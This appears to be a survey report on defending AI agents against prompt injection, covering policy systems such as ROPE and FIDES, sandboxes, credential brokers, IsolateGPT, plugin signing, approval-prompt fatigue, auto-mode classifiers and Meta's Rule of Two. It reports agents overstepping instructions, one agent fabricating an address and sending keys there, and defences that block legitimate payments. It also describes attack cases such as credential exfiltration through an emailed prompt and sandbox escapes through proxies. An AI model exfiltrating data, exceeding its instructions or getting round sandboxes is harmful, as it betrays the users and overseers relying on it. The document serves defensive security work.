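ROPE's router can still make ordinary mistakes. When Ma and colleagues replaced the router's model, Claude Opus 4.8, with cheaper ones, the replacements loosened the default rules more often, and the share of successful attacks rose from 0.3% to between 1.6% and 5.8%. Ma and colleagues then stopped the router from loosening any default. No attacks succeeded, but the agent completed at most 18.3% of its tasks with the cheaper routers, compared with 36.7% for the original system.

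### When the next step is in the document

An agent can't plan some tasks without reading a stranger's text. Costa and colleagues found that this applies to only 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks, but to 44% of its banking tasks and 43% of its Slack tasks. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which is also what a successful prompt injection makes an agent do. FIDES blocks many of these tasks by design.

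In one AgentDyn task, the user asks the agent to follow a colleague's emailed instructions for updating a project. DRIFT blocked the first necessary step, because a plan based on the request alone couldn't include it. Another defence, PFI, hid the email's sender and subject from the planning model, which then couldn't find the email. ROPE completed the task.

Hiding data can also cause new mistakes. When a user asked the agent to send some keys to a colleague whose address was in the inbox, PFI hid the address from the planning model, which made one up and sent the keys there.

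ROPE can block legitimate actions that depend on a value found only in a document. For example, a user asked the agent to download an electricity bill and pay it according to the instructions inside. ROPE blocked the payment because the account number appeared only in the bill, and it could not accept that number without also accepting a forged one in the same place. Of 411 harmless test runs, 215 failed, and ROPE had blocked a call in 96 of those. In 83 of the 96, the legitimate value appeared only in text an attacker could have written.

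Ma and colleagues reply that failing to act is better than acting on an attacker's value, and that users can avoid the problem by putting more detail in the request. That is reasonable for a payment to a known supplier but less helpful for a new one. The user wanted the agent to find the account number and would now have to copy it from the bill, perhaps without knowing whether it is genuine.

### False facts and permitted messages

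A label records where a value came from but doesn't show whether it is true. If the supplier gives a false delivery date, the comparison can repeat that date and still go to the manager, because every step follows the rules. Labels help against agent data injection, such as a forged sender, if the host takes the sender from the mail system rather than the message text.

Costa and colleagues say that a company could require every argument, including the message, to contain only trusted data. That would protect the manager from a manipulated summary, but only by preventing the agent from emailing her anything based on the proposal.

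Before adding the adaptive attacker, Ma and colleagues classified all 51 attacks that succeeded against ROPE across both benchmarks. In 23, the agent's reply recommended a hotel that the attacker wanted to promote, and no tool call was involved. In 21, harmful content went to a permitted destination, such as a phishing link in a message to a colleague the user had named. In the other seven, the user had let untrusted text alone determine a sensitive value. They think no defence that checks only tool calls can stop the first group, and suggest that platforms could reduce the second by certifying content as well as identity.

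### Wrong labels

FIDES depends on correctly labelled data, but most files in an office have no such labels. A host can use an email's sender and recipients to guess who may read it, although the email may have been shared more widely. The host might also label contract.docx as trusted because the company's lawyers wrote it. That label would be wrong if one of them had pasted in a clause from the supplier's earlier draft.

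Files that agents write make this harder. In Måløy's attack on Copilot, a label based on location would have marked the altered report as trusted. The host would have to save the untrusted label with the report when Copilot created it, and every program that later copied the text would have to preserve that label.

ROPE avoids this by never trusting an unsigned file, which is why the electricity bill goes unpaid. It does trust protected records, so the agent's writes must not put unchecked values into them. Ma and colleagues prove that their check maintains this condition, provided the records start out clean and the rules for writing to a field are at least as strict as the rules for using its contents.

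A company could also scan a document with a detector and mark it as trusted if the detector finds nothing. Costa and colleagues mention this option but warn that relying on detectors can weaken the guarantee. If an attacker's text got past the detector, the rest of the system would treat it as the company's own.

### Who writes the policies

Each design also needs someone to decide what to permit. CaMeL's policies are Python functions, which a programmer has to write and maintain. CaMeLoT can derive some rules from ordinary language, but a person still has to know what to require. ScopeGate has the operator set the lists, which works well for refunds to a few known accounts but less well for an office worker who emails new people every week.

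ClawGuard reduces this work by drafting rules for each task, though the quality of the rules depends on the model. With no approvals, normal task completion fell by 8.1% with GPT-5.4 and 21.6% with DeepSeek-V3.2. The difference is probably because stronger models write more precise rules.

For ROPE, Claude Opus 4.8 drafted the list of sensitive arguments from the tools' descriptions, and the researchers reviewed it. They say this is a limited, one-time job for each environment, and that forgetting an argument removes protection only for that argument. But plugins change, and if the manager's mail connector added a tool for scheduling messages, someone would have to add the tool's recipient field to the list. Until then, ScopeGate would refuse the new tool, while ROPE, which treated every unlisted tool as read-only in its tests, would let it send messages to anyone.

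## How far do sandboxes, permissions and approval prompts limit the damage?

Until someone updates the list, ROPE won't stop a misled model from scheduling a message to the supplier. The damage then depends on what the agent's code can reach, what its credentials allow and whether a person stops the action. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* calls the damage a failure could do its "blast radius". It notes that newer models fail less often but can do more harm when they do, because people give them more access.

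### What the code shares with the host

A sandbox can separate code from the host computer in several ways, which differ mainly in how much of the host's kernel the code can use. The kernel is the core of an operating system and controls every program's access to files, memory and devices.

| Method | What the code shares with the host | Cost | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | The whole kernel | Starts fast and runs at nearly full speed | A kernel flaw lets the code out |
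| Hardened container | A small part of the kernel, behind a substitute | Slower file and network operations, and some programs don't work | The substitute and the host both have flaws |
| Small virtual machine | The processor and the software that runs virtual machines | Extra memory and start-up time for a second kernel | A flaw in that software, or an overly broad shared folder |
| WebAssembly | The host program's process, but only a fenced-off part of its memory | Developers must recompile the software, which is hard for large programs | A flaw in the runtime, or an overly powerful function that the host provides |

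WebAssembly is a format for compiled programs. A WebAssembly program can use only its own block of memory and the functions the host gives it, so the format suits a small parser better than a complete office suite. Firefox confines some of its font and media libraries this way, whereas an OLE component in Word's process ran without these limits.

Anthropic isolates each of its three main agent products differently. Claude's web chat runs code on Anthropic's servers in gVisor, a hardened container, and each session gets a fresh file system. Claude Cowork runs code in a virtual machine on the user's computer, because Anthropic doesn't expect office workers to judge shell commands. Claude Code needs a developer's own files and programs, so its sandbox uses the operating system's built-in restrictions and shares the computer's kernel.

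The weakest part of a sandbox is often outside the barrier itself. ChatMate got out of a container through a helper service. In May 2026, Anthropic reported that its virtual machine software and gVisor had been dependable, while a proxy it wrote itself had failed. Accomplish AI later demonstrated its escape from Cowork's virtual machine. Outsiders can seldom compare the reliability of a sandbox's parts in this way. Willison (2026) complains that sandbox makers rarely document their sandboxes well enough for him to know how far to trust them.

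Strong isolation also prevents the company's own security software from monitoring the agent. Corporate customers asked Anthropic why their monitoring tools didn't work inside Cowork, and the answer was that the virtual machine also blocked them. Administrators can retrieve logs afterwards, which helps an investigation but doesn't replace live monitoring.

### Why file and network limits need each other

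If the manager's agent can read every file on her laptop and connect to any server, a single script it is tricked into running can send all those files off the laptop. Blocking network access stops that script from sending them, but this isn't enough if the script can write anywhere, because it can change files that other programs later run or read settings from.

Claude Code has a setting that removes the sandbox's file limits but keeps its network limits. Anthropic's documentation warns that a command could then alter a start-up file or Claude Code's own settings to get wider access the next time. The network limits apply only to commands inside the sandbox, so they don't restrict code that such a command causes to run outside it.

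Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) introduced the two limits together. Both limits also apply to any program that a sandboxed command starts, because a script could otherwise avoid them by launching another script.

In an internal test at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher emailed an employee a ready-made prompt that looked like ordinary teamwork, and the employee gave it to Claude Code. Along with routine steps, the prompt told Claude to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside server. Anthropic ran the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials 24 times. The company's safeguards in the model compare Claude's actions with the user's request, which in this case included sending the credentials. Either keeping the credentials out of Claude's reach or blocking the upload would have helped.

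### A safer setup for the manager's agent

The manager's company could apply the same limits to each stage of her request. It could open proposal.docx in a disposable environment that contains only that file and has no credentials or network connection. The comparison script could run in a second environment with read-only access to the two documents. Cowork offers read-only folders and folders where the agent can change files but not delete them.

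If the script needs the network, its traffic should go through a proxy that checks more than the destination. Anthropic learned this from the attack in which Cowork uploaded a user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account. It now says that permitting a domain grants access to every function reachable there. The repaired proxy passes requests to Anthropic only if they carry the session token issued to Cowork's virtual machine, so it rejects requests that use the attacker's key. It also blocks request headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch other addresses. Anthropic put the proxy inside the virtual machine because its servers can't tell Cowork's requests apart from those of other customers.

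The manager's credentials should stay outside the sandbox. Cowork keeps them in her computer's keychain and gives the virtual machine a limited token that Anthropic can revoke separately. This prevents theft of the credentials but not misuse of the access they provide. For example, code in Copilot Cowork's sandbox could read mail through the agent's tools without having access to a password.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends short-lived credentials, each limited to a particular task and resource and issued by a separate service called a broker. For example, the broker could issue a token that lets an agent send one message to a manager, if the mail system supports such a narrow permission. OpenAI also warns that stopping an agent doesn't cancel the tokens it has already received, so a company using agents has to be able to stop an agent and cancel its tokens.

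Every helper outside the sandbox also needs to check both the caller and the request, as ChatMate and PromptArmor's attack on Copilot Cowork showed.

### What current products leave outside

Each plugin should also have its own environment, so that a hostile mail connector can't read the files of an accounting connector. Anthropic's desktop products don't do this for local MCP servers. Cowork originally ran these servers in its virtual machine, but Anthropic moved them onto the user's computer because updates to the virtual machine kept breaking them, the servers were hard to audit, and some had to work with local programs such as databases. Anthropic now treats them like any other software a user installs, and leaves administrators to decide which ones to allow.

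Those practical reasons are legitimate, but they leave the virtual machine unable to contain a malicious local plugin. Anthropic also moved the part of Cowork that runs the agent out of the virtual machine, because the whole product had become unusable when the virtual machine failed to start. It considers the added security risk minimal, since the code the agent executes still runs inside.

Claude Code's sandbox has larger gaps. According to Anthropic's documentation as of October 2026, it is off by default and covers only shell commands. The tools that read and edit files follow separate permission rules, and local MCP servers run with the user's full access. On Windows, the sandbox works only within a Linux subsystem. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it by default.

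Claude can also ask to retry a blocked command outside the sandbox. If the user has already created a rule that allows the command, the retry runs without another prompt. Administrators can turn off these retries and make Claude Code quit when the sandbox is unavailable. They can also run all of Claude Code in a container or virtual machine, which isolates the plugins along with the commands.

### IsolateGPT

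*IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024), presented at the 2025 Network and Distributed System Security Symposium, describes a research system that keeps plugins separate. Each app runs in a "spoke" with its own process, memory and instance of the language model. A central hub receives the user's request, plans which apps it needs and starts their spokes.

Suppose the manager asks for an email with a file from her cloud drive attached:

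1. The hub starts the mail app's spoke and, with her permission, passes on the request and any data it needs.
2. The mail spoke asks the hub for a way to fetch a file.
3. The hub replies with the format that such a request must have.
4. The mail spoke fills in the format, and the hub passes the request to the drive app's spoke if the manager agrees.
5. The drive spoke returns the file through the hub, again with her agreement.

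Ordinary code carries the messages between spokes, so text from one app can't make it skip a step. The hub also compares each request with the plan it made before any app ran. If the plan didn't include the drive app, the permission dialog warns the manager that the request is unexpected.

Wu and colleagues tested 1,598 attacks in which apps tried to control each other or steal data. Without isolation, 20.2% succeeded. With isolation, 7.6% reached a permission dialog, which always included a warning, and the rest failed without involving the user. Between zero and 7.6% of the attacks would therefore succeed with isolation, depending on how users respond. The warnings would be much less useful if legitimate requests often triggered them too.

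Isolation didn't reduce the share of benchmark tasks that the system completed correctly, but it made some of them much slower:

| Type of request | Average time without isolation | With isolation |
|---|---|---|
| No app | 19.5 seconds | 21.4 seconds |
| One app | 32.0 seconds | 39.2 seconds |
| Several apps | 30.3 seconds | 65.3 seconds |
| Several apps that share data | 24.7 seconds | 49.3 seconds |

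IsolateGPT took less than 30% longer on about three-quarters of the requests. On a sample of the requests, it cost 1.85 times as much to run, mostly because it used more copies of the model for planning. The tests used GPT-4 and started every spoke from scratch, so a finished product could be faster.

IsolateGPT isn't designed to stop attacks within a single app. A stranger's email can still mislead the mail spoke, which can both read and send messages. IsolateGPT asks the user before an app does anything irreversible, such as sending an email, so here too the outcome depends on an approval prompt.

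### Signatures, fixed versions and registries

A company can also try to keep hostile plugins out. One method is signing. The publisher uses a secret key to compute a signature $s$ from the plugin's files $m$, and anyone with the matching public key $k$ can check it:

$$\text{Verify}(k, m, s) = \text{true}$$

A valid signature means that someone with the secret key signed exactly these files and that nobody has changed them since. It identifies the plugin's publisher, assuming nobody stole the key, but doesn't show what the plugin does. A criminal can sign malware with his own key. A signature also may not help if someone takes over an honest publisher's account, as happened with Cyberhaven's browser extension, because the publishing system may sign whatever the account uploads.

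Pinning a local plugin's version stops it from changing unnoticed, if the company also pins its dependencies. Pinning can't prevent unnoticed changes to a plugin that runs on its maker's server. Anthropic suggests trying unreviewed remote tools with fake data first, which could expose a crude attack but not one that starts only when the server receives real data.

Anthropic also points out that fixed versions, signatures and code reviews guard against malicious code but not prompt injection, which can arrive through a legitimate connector.

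A reviewed registry adds a person's judgement about what a plugin should be able to do. OpenAI recommends that companies list their approved tools, with an owner and an expected effect for each, and use a gateway to block everything else. If an update lets a read-only connector write, the gateway should block the new action until the owner has reviewed it. This would catch the scheduling tool that ROPE missed.

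The result depends on the quality of the review, and most of the public marketplaces that OX Security tried accepted its test server. Cyata and OpenAI both advise companies to test tools in combination.

### How people answer approval prompts

A product can also ask the user before taking an action that isolation and permissions allow. People were already clicking through Protected View's warning when it kept them from their work. Claude Code's users approved about 93% of its prompts by Anthropic's earlier count, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. Most of the requests were probably safe, so these rates alone don't prove that people were careless.

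In an experiment, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which fits the idea that repeated prompts wear people down. The testers knew they were in a study and weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than developers normally are.

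This matters for any defence that ends in a dialog. If people approved IsolateGPT's dialogs as often as the testers approved dangerous commands, the share of successful attacks would be

$$0.076 \times 0.864 \approx 0.066$$

or 6.6%, not far below the maximum. IsolateGPT's explicit warnings would probably do better than that, but Wu and colleagues didn't measure how users respond to them.

People seem to look harder at larger decisions. Users reject 39% of the whole plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests, though some of those rejections are surely about the plan's quality rather than safety. OpenAI advises showing the proposed effect, the data involved and the destination. The manager could judge "send contract terms to the supplier" more easily than a request to use the mail tool, as long as the description doesn't itself come from forged data.

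An approval prompt also has to appear before the agent does anything risky. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, researchers reported three flaws in which Claude Code processed a project's files before asking whether the user trusted the folder. In one, a settings file could start a program before the user was asked. Anthropic fixed the flaws by making Claude Code read such settings only after the user agrees.

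### Asking less often

Anthropic lets Claude Code run commands inside a sandbox without approval, which the company says cut prompts by 84%. The sandbox limits what these unreviewed commands can do.

The second way, called auto mode, replaces most of the remaining approval prompts with a classifier. It became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several paid plans in August 2026, and in October Anthropic announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results that tools return. Text in a malicious document therefore can't reach the classifier directly. But without the tool results, the classifier can't determine whether a value in a call came from a reliable record or from a stranger.

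In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%). The testers refused only six that it would have allowed, so adding their review would have raised the total to just 943.

The classifier does worse when an action is close to what the user wanted. In an earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In the cases it missed, it usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. It also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, though each mistake normally led only to a retry.

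An outside company, Trajectory Labs, ran prompt injection tests for Anthropic. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with a similar feature in OpenAI's Codex. But only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the newest Claude models even without permission checks, so the test provides little evidence of how much protection auto mode adds.

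These comparisons come from Anthropic, which sells auto mode, and they measure it against what users actually do. This comparison suits someone who approves everything. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. Anthropic concedes that auto mode may be a step backwards for a careful reviewer, and it still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes. *Auto mode for Claude Code* also recommends using it in an isolated environment, because the classifier may let risky actions through.

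### The Rule of Two

If people can review only a few actions well, a company has to choose which ones to show them. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) proposes a simple test based on three properties of a session:

- $A$: the agent processes untrusted input.
- $B$: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- $C$: it can change something or communicate externally.

An agent may act on its own with any two of these. If it needs all three, a person or some other reliable check has to supervise it:

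$$A \land B \land C \Rightarrow \text{supervision}$$

The rule builds on Willison's lethal trifecta, but $C$ includes changes as well as communication, so it also covers an agent that deletes the company's files without sending them anywhere.

The manager's request has all three properties, since the agent reads the supplier's proposal ($A$), has access to the confidential contract ($B$) and sends an email ($C$). Her company could remove $C$ by letting the agent write only to her, and then no approval prompt would be necessary. It could remove $A$ by accepting only documents from trusted authors, but then the agent couldn't compare the proposal with the contract. Removing $B$ would take away the agent's access to the contract. If the agent has to email the supplier, someone should read the message before it goes out.

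Meta acknowledges several weaknesses in the rule. A user may approve the action without reading it, and the experiment with testers suggests this is common. Some agents are meant to work in the background, so stopping for a person's approval defeats their purpose. The rule also doesn't prevent false statements in an answer. An agent without $C$ can still tell the manager that a $1,000 budget is $1,000,000, and she may act on it herself.

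The rule can also fail across sessions, because it applies to only one at a time. One session could read the proposal and save a summary, and a later session could read that summary along with private mail and send a message. If the company treats the summary as its own trusted document, each session appears to follow the rule, but together they have all three properties. Måløy's altered reports spread between Copilot sessions in much this way. Anthropic expects the problem to grow as agents keep more memory and files between sessions.

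The rule also treats each property as either present or absent, so reading one invoice and reading the whole mailbox both count as $B$. Noma Security, whose advice Help Net Security reports, would instead match the amount of approval to what the agent can do. An agent that can run any code would need a person's agreement for almost everything, and a read-only agent would need much less. This approach is more precise but harder to apply, and for an agent with broad powers it brings back the constant prompts that people stop reading. Evoke Security (2025), a security vendor, calls Meta's rule a good start but says companies should also map how data and actions move through each workflow. Such a map could reveal the saved summary, which a check of either session alone would miss.
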